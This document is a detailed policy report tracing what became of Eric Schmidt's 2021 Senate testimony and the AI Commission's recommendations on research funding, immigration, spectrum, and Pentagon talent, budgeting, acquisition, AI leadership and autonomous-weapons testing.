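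He also wanted more research funding overall. He told Senator Gillibrand that research funding was lower as a share of GDP than at the time of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. This was true of federal funding but not of the total, because companies now spend far more than they did then. He told Senator Tuberville that the Commission wanted to double the AI research budget. Its final report went further and proposed doubling non-defence AI research spending every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was still urging Congress to reach that figure.

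The CHIPS and Science Act authorised large increases in science funding, but Congress appropriated much less. For fiscal year 2024, the act authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, and Congress provided about $9.1 billion.

### A technology council under the vice president

Schmidt endorsed creating a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House. The vice president would chair it, and a senior White House coordinator would oversee a national technology strategy and its funding. He told the senators that plenty of people in government were doing useful work but weren't connected enough, and he wanted them united around "five or six or seven activities".

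Biden divided the work among several bodies. In 2022 he set up a council, led jointly by his economic, security and science advisers, to oversee the chip subsidies. In 2023 he added a White House AI Council under his deputy chief of staff. Trump appointed David Sacks as White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and Sacks produced the July 2025 AI Action Plan with the president's science adviser and the secretary of state. None of these arrangements put one senior official in charge of priorities and budgets across all the fields on Schmidt's list.

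Congress came closer to adopting the list of key technologies he wanted. The CHIPS and Science Act named ten key technology areas for a new NSF directorate, including AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, biotechnology and advanced communications. It also required a national science and technology strategy. In 2023 Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner proposed an office to compare American technology with that of rival countries. The office would have provided analysis but would not have had the power to direct spending.

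### High-skilled immigration

Schmidt wanted faster reform of visas such as the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, and said that foreigners who earned doctorates in the United States should be able to stay. When Senator Kaine asked how much immigration reform mattered to the country's technological edge, Brad Smith, rather than Schmidt, answered that it was a very high priority. Smith wanted graduates in high-demand fields to be assured early of a green card, which gives permanent residence.

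Senator Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, was just as sympathetic. He called the green-card backlog "immoral" and said he had long tried to remove the per-country limits. But he thought attempts at comprehensive reform tended to block smaller improvements, and he asked how to handle the security risk. Schmidt said he and Smith had been making the same case in Washington for 30 years. He suggested asking Chinese applicants about ties to particular groups and removing anyone who was found to have lied.

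That would catch a spy only after the government had found the lie "through some mechanism", as Schmidt put it. He made a better argument about the harm of excluding Chinese researchers. He told Cramer that the Commission had found they were "the number one foreigners on the key papers" in AI, so expelling them all would damage American leadership. Later evidence supports him. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about as many leading AI researchers in American institutions had taken their first degrees in China (38%) as in the United States (37%).

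The best chance for immigration reform came during the negotiations over the CHIPS and Science Act. The House version exempted foreigners with doctorates in science and technology, and some with master's degrees, from the annual limits on green cards. The Senate version had no such provision, and Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, opposed adding immigration to the bill. The negotiators left the exemption out. Biden then made smaller changes by executive action, such as clearer guidance for scientists applying under existing visa categories.

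Since 2025, immigration policy has mostly moved away from Schmidt's proposals. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, although Trump later said that 600,000 of them would be welcome. In September Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for one year. Another rule favours better-paid applicants when demand exceeds the annual limit. That may help experienced AI engineers, but it makes staying harder for new graduates, whom Schmidt most wanted to keep.

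### 5G, allies and standards

Schmidt wanted the government to spend the proceeds of its latest spectrum auction on 5G networks. He put the proceeds at $81 billion in writing and $80 billion when speaking. Congress did not adopt the proposal. The infrastructure law of November 2021 provided $65 billion for broadband, but that money came from other funds and was mainly for home connections.

He also told Senator Rounds that companies could share military spectrum if the armed forces always had priority, as a police car does on a highway. In 2025 Congress renewed the government's power to auction spectrum but exempted the main band they had discussed, 3.1 to 3.45 gigahertz, which the military kept. Companies did not get the shared network Schmidt had proposed.

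Schmidt told Kaine that the United States should build "every possible technological sharing path" with about ten countries, which he called the T-10. He named Israel, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and South Korea, with India as a possible member. The T-10 was never formed, but smaller arrangements were. Japan and the Netherlands joined the American restrictions on chip-making equipment in 2023, and in December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI and chip supply chains whose members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel.

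Senator Rosen asked about China's efforts to gain influence in the international bodies that set technical standards. Schmidt said that China had found a way to hold a majority of the members in the body responsible for 5G. This was an exaggeration, since Chinese companies were one of the largest groups there but not a majority. He and Smith advised the government to concentrate on the standards that mattered most. The Biden administration did roughly that in May 2023, with a national standards strategy that prioritized a list of critical technologies, including AI, semiconductors and communications.

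## What became of his proposals for the Pentagon?

The Pentagon changed its organisation and buying rules in many of the ways Schmidt proposed, though often years later and in a different form. But spending fell well short of both his targets, and nobody built the academy or the civilian reserve he wanted.

### Why new technology stalled

In his written statement, Schmidt argued that the Pentagon's problem was "not innovation, but innovation adoption". Its budget paid for basic research and finished weapons but made it hard to fund the prototypes and experiments in between. Many new products fail in this gap, which people in the field call the valley of death.

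At the hearing, Reed asked about the budget process itself, known as PPBE (Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution). Schmidt replied that anyone with a new idea has to plan for it and then wait about two years for the money. Suppose an Army officer finds a useful piece of software in January 2027:

1. By that summer, the Army writes the software into its spending proposal for fiscal year 2029.
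2. In the autumn, the defense secretary's staff review the proposal and settle it with the White House.
3. The president sends the budget to Congress in early 2028.
4. If Congress passes it on time, the money arrives in October 2028, 21 months after the officer's discovery.

Congress is often late in passing the annual budget, and the temporary funding laws it passes in the meantime usually forbid new programmes. Carlisle, who had worked on Air Force budgets, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that a small business "cannot survive two years on a promise".

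Schmidt's other complaint was about requirements, the documents that set out what a new system must do. He said that in a normal company, engineers and product managers discuss an idea and its cost before the boss approves it, while military officials write the requirements without hearing from the people who will build the system. Nobody tells them that one item will double the price, so the list grows and "you end up with a camel rather than a horse". He overstated the problem when he said officials were not allowed to share the requirements with the builders. The rules let officials consult companies early, but many avoid it because they fear a losing bidder will file a legal protest.

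Schmidt also could not understand why the Pentagon didn't use the special buying powers that Congress had already given it. Carlisle said later in the hearing that this was because programme managers are promoted for staying on budget and on schedule, not for taking risks. If he was right, new legal powers alone would change little.

### From the Commission's report to law

In May 2021 Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, announced two bills based on the Commission's final report. *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*, from Heinrich's office, describes both. One would have put a chief digital recruiting officer in the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, and created a $50 million Pentagon fund for AI prototypes. The other was about teaching junior officers and defence leaders to use AI. In the House,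 Representatives Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik added nearly a dozen amendments drawn from the Commission's recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*.

Parts of this work became law in the NDAA for fiscal year 2022, which Biden signed on 27 December 2021. The act required the Pentagon to appoint a recruiting officer, set goals for using AI, and plan the shared computing infrastructure that Schmidt had asked for. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022) lists a course on emerging technology that would become compulsory within five years for all generals, admirals and senior civilian executives.

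Section 247 of the law required the defense secretary to report annually for two years on every Commission recommendation that concerned the department. ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* reproduces the text. If the secretary accepted a recommendation, the report had to give a timeline, a plan and any extra money or powers needed. If he rejected it, or said that the department was already doing it, he had to explain why. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee would have required two briefings a year instead of one and a list of the relevant funding in the president's budget.

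These reports went to the congressional defence committees. The law did not require the Pentagon to publish them, and no public version appears to exist.

*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter item relaying a Wired article, reports that more than 190 laws passed in 2021 alone included recommendations from the Commission. That count cannot be right, because the NDAA that Biden signed in the last week of that year was only the 81st law of a Congress that had begun in January. The figure may refer to individual provisions or draft bills.

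Moulton and Banks (2022) made a more careful count for a different body, the House task force on the future of defence, which they had led. They reviewed its 55 detailed recommendations, some of which overlapped with the Commission's, and rated 14 as fully or nearly fully implemented, 34 as partly implemented or started, and 7 as stalled. The "partly" rating was generous, since it could mean that legislation was still pending.

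### Talent

Schmidt wrote that no pilot scheme or internship would end the Pentagon's shortage of technical staff. He wanted a Digital Service Academy to train civilian technologists as seriously as the country trains officers, and a civilian National Reserve of people with digital skills. He also wanted soldiers and civilians to be able to spend their careers in software, data science or AI. He wrote that many experts left because the department kept moving them into unrelated jobs.

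The NDAA for fiscal year 2023 created a Cyber and Digital Service Academy, but it is a scholarship program rather than the new school Schmidt proposed. The Pentagon pays for degrees at existing universities, and the graduates then work for it. Congress did not pass a 2021 bill by Representatives Tony Gonzales and Robin Kelly to create the reserve, which they called the National Digital Reserve Corps. Its members would have worked for the government for 30 days a year.

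More came of his proposal for specialist careers. The fiscal 2022 law required the government's personnel office to create or update job categories for software and data specialists. In December 2025 the Army created a career field for officers in AI and machine learning, and planned to transfer the first officers into it during 2026.

The Trump administration has mostly tried to bring in outsiders. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. That December the personnel office announced the US Tech Force, which was to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for up to two years, starting in 2026. But nearly everyone in the Defense Digital Service, a small Pentagon team of engineers recruited largely from industry, had resigned in the spring of 2025.

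In 2022, Moulton and Banks called many of the government's efforts on talent "scattershot," and the description still fits. Two-year postings can help an agency finish a project, but they don't give it the permanent technical workforce that Schmidt wanted.

At the hearing, Schmidt told Senator Rick Scott that every four-star general should have 50 programmers "to just solve problems". His example was Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies around the world. On a visit, he had seen uniformed staff sitting at two screens, reading an order number from one system and typing it into the other. He told Senator Duckworth that the command had about 80 separate systems and needed to replace them with a more unified system with modern security.

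With about 40 four-star officers at the time, the idea would have taken roughly 2,000 programmers, a small number for a department with more than two million uniformed personnel. The Pentagon never made it a rule. A few programmers could have ended the retyping quickly, but someone would have had to maintain their code for as long as the old systems lasted.

### Money

Schmidt wanted the Pentagon to spend at least 3.4% of its budget on science and technology (S&T), up from 2.3%. S&T covers the early stages of defence research, which are basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. On a notional budget of $700 billion, the change would have raised annual S&T spending by $7.7 billion, from $16.1 billion to $23.8 billion.

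The first law after the hearing made a modest start toward Schmidt's target for science and technology (S&T) spending. The *FY22 NDAA Executive Summary*, a committee's account of its bill, lists an authorised S&T increase of more than $1 billion. For fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon requested about $17.2 billion for S&T out of some $850 billion, or 2%, which was a lower share than the one Schmidt had complained about. Congress usually adds several billion dollars to the request, but reaching his target would have taken a total of about $29 billion.

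He also wanted spending on AI research and development to rise from around $1.5 billion a year to at least $8 billion by 2025. The Commission's final report set the same target. Work said at the report's release that it would be "expensive and require a significant change in mindset", according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021).

The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025, less than a quarter of the target. The comparison is rough, because the Pentagon and the Commission were evidently counting different things. The department put its AI request for fiscal year 2022 at $874 million, according to the Congressional Research Service, but a few months earlier Schmidt had put annual spending at nearly twice that. Some AI work is also classified or included in the budgets of larger weapons programmes.

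The 2026 figures are even harder to compare. Schmidt's $8 billion target was for research on AI and for building it into existing systems, not for buying fleets of drones. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems" in 2026, a year after his target date, but about $9.4 billion of this was for drones and other remotely operated aircraft, and much of the rest was for boats and submarines.

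### Who runs AI at the Pentagon

Schmidt told Ernst that the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) should remain a three-star officer because "in the military, hierarchy determines everything." He added in writing that this officer should report directly to the defense secretary or the deputy secretary. The JAIC started at a lower level. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the Pentagon set it up in 2018 under its chief information officer to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year.

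The JAIC remained the Pentagon's lead AI office for less than a year after the hearing. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of its successor, the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the CDAO also took over the Defense Digital Service and the department's chief data officer. The CDAO reported directly to Hicks, as Schmidt had wanted, but its first head was a civilian, Craig Martell, who had run machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft.

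Access to the deputy secretary did not prevent delays. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the department's main AI policy documents were still drafts in June 2024, more than two years after Hicks's office had ordered them. As a result, other parts of the Pentagon were unsure what the CDAO was responsible for.

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO down a level, to report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. This went against Schmidt's advice about the JAIC, but it made it easier for the under secretary to coordinate the department's scattered innovation offices, as he had also recommended. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* gives a reason for caution. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly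 said that this "impeded its influence". Congress later made the unit's director report directly to the defense secretary, and could do the same for the CDAO.

Schmidt had also asked for a steering committee on emerging technology with three chairs: the Pentagon's deputy secretary, the second-ranking official in national intelligence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Congress had already permitted such a committee, but without the intelligence agencies, and he thought their absence would hurt coordination. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered a committee on the future of AI led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman, again without the intelligence official as a leader.

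### Four projects and a new way of buying

Schmidt's clearest influence on the law came from one answer to Senator Thom Tillis, who had asked how to speed up defence innovation. Schmidt proposed that the next NDAA name four projects for the Pentagon to run "radically differently", outside the normal procurement rules. He suggested one each in missiles, satellites, personnel and some other area. A joint committee from Congress and the Pentagon would oversee them.

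The Senate Armed Services Committee put a version of Schmidt's proposal in its bill and credited his 23 February testimony in its report. The provision became section 833 of the fiscal 2022 NDAA. Wifcon's *Pilot Program on Acquisition Practices for Emerging Technologies* reprints both texts. The Pentagon had to choose at least four projects, considering missiles, space, personnel and energy, and write a "significantly novel" buying plan for each. Officials could waive the department's own rules but not federal statutes. Congress dropped the joint committee Schmidt had proposed and left the choice of projects to a Pentagon under secretary, advised by a panel of other defence officials.

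The pilot must end by 27 December 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon ever awarded the four agreements. The same law includes a separate pilot that helps companies get finished products into military use. Edwards (2022) reported in *DOD to Fund 10 Projects via Tech Procurement Pilot Program* that the Pentagon had chosen that pilot's first ten projects by July 2022.

Schmidt wanted budget process pilots immediately and "more sweeping reform" later. He praised one pilot that let software teams use a single account. Normally, the Pentagon pays for development, purchase and maintenance from separate accounts, which makes little sense for software that programmers improve every week.

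The fiscal 2022 law also created an independent commission on PPBE (McGarry, *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2022). The commission reported in March 2024 and largely agreed with Schmidt. The commissioners recommended replacing PPBE with a system that would organise the budget around military capabilities, use fewer kinds of funding and let officials move money more easily between projects. They also wanted to let the Pentagon start some new programmes under temporary funding laws. The department adopted some of the smaller changes, but PPBE was still in place at the end of 2025. The hardest changes need the consent of the appropriations committees, which would give up some control over Pentagon spending.

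The Trump administration has moved faster on requirements and buying. In August 2025 the Pentagon abolished its central process for writing and approving requirements, and set up a group to work with companies earlier on military problems. This resembled the feedback between users and builders that Schmidt had said was missing. In November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put senior officials in charge of portfolios of related weapons, gave them more freedom to move money between programmes, and told the department to look for commercial products first. In December Congress wrote parts of this approach into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026.

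These changes could shorten the path from an idea to a contract, but weapons programmes take years, so it is too early to judge the results. The changes also leave most of the two-year wait for funding in place.

### What the military should use AI for

Ernst asked Schmidt which one or two uses of AI the Pentagon should prioritise. Schmidt said senior leaders wanted a battlefield command centre that would combine data from all their sensors and suggest what to do, but he advised against starting there because it was hard to build and the data sat in systems that did not connect. He recommended starting with machine vision and monitoring, because the military "spends most of its time watching things" and computers could already do much of that better.

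The Pentagon has pursued both at once. Project Maven, which began with drone footage, grew into a system that also combines other intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. By 2025 the department had raised the ceiling on its main Maven contract with Palantir to about $1.3 billion. The CDAO also took over a series of experiments in sharing data between commands, according to its own history. In February 2024 Hicks announced that a first version of the joint command network was working.

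Schmidt had also asked in writing for an AI team at each combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport. The Pentagon began sending data and AI specialists to the commands in 2021, months after the hearing.

### Testing and human judgement

In his written statement, Schmidt argued that rushing to adopt AI would backfire if the systems proved unpredictable and service members stopped trusting them. He thought autonomous weapons could be more precise and so kill fewer civilians, but that bad design or misuse could escalate a conflict. He asked for "an entirely new approach" to testing that would continue after a system entered service and give the whole department better tools and test ranges. He also raised the ethical question of what role human judgement should play in using lethal force, but did not propose a rule.

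The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that it revised in January 2023. It requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders may do this in advance, for example by deciding where and for how long a weapon can operate, so a person need not approve each strike. The directive also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

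In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational tests of major weapons from 94 people to 46, saying that it duplicated work elsewhere. Congress, however, has sought more testing of AI. That July, Maher (2025) reported in *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI* on a Senate plan for teams to test and experiment with AI. The final NDAA included a team to assess the models that the department uses.

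In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over who should set limits on the use of the company's models. Anthropic wanted to bar their use for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. That standard leaves the Pentagon considerable discretion because its rule on human judgment is a policy rather than a statute. A defense secretary can change the rule without a vote in Congress and need only notify the defense committees.
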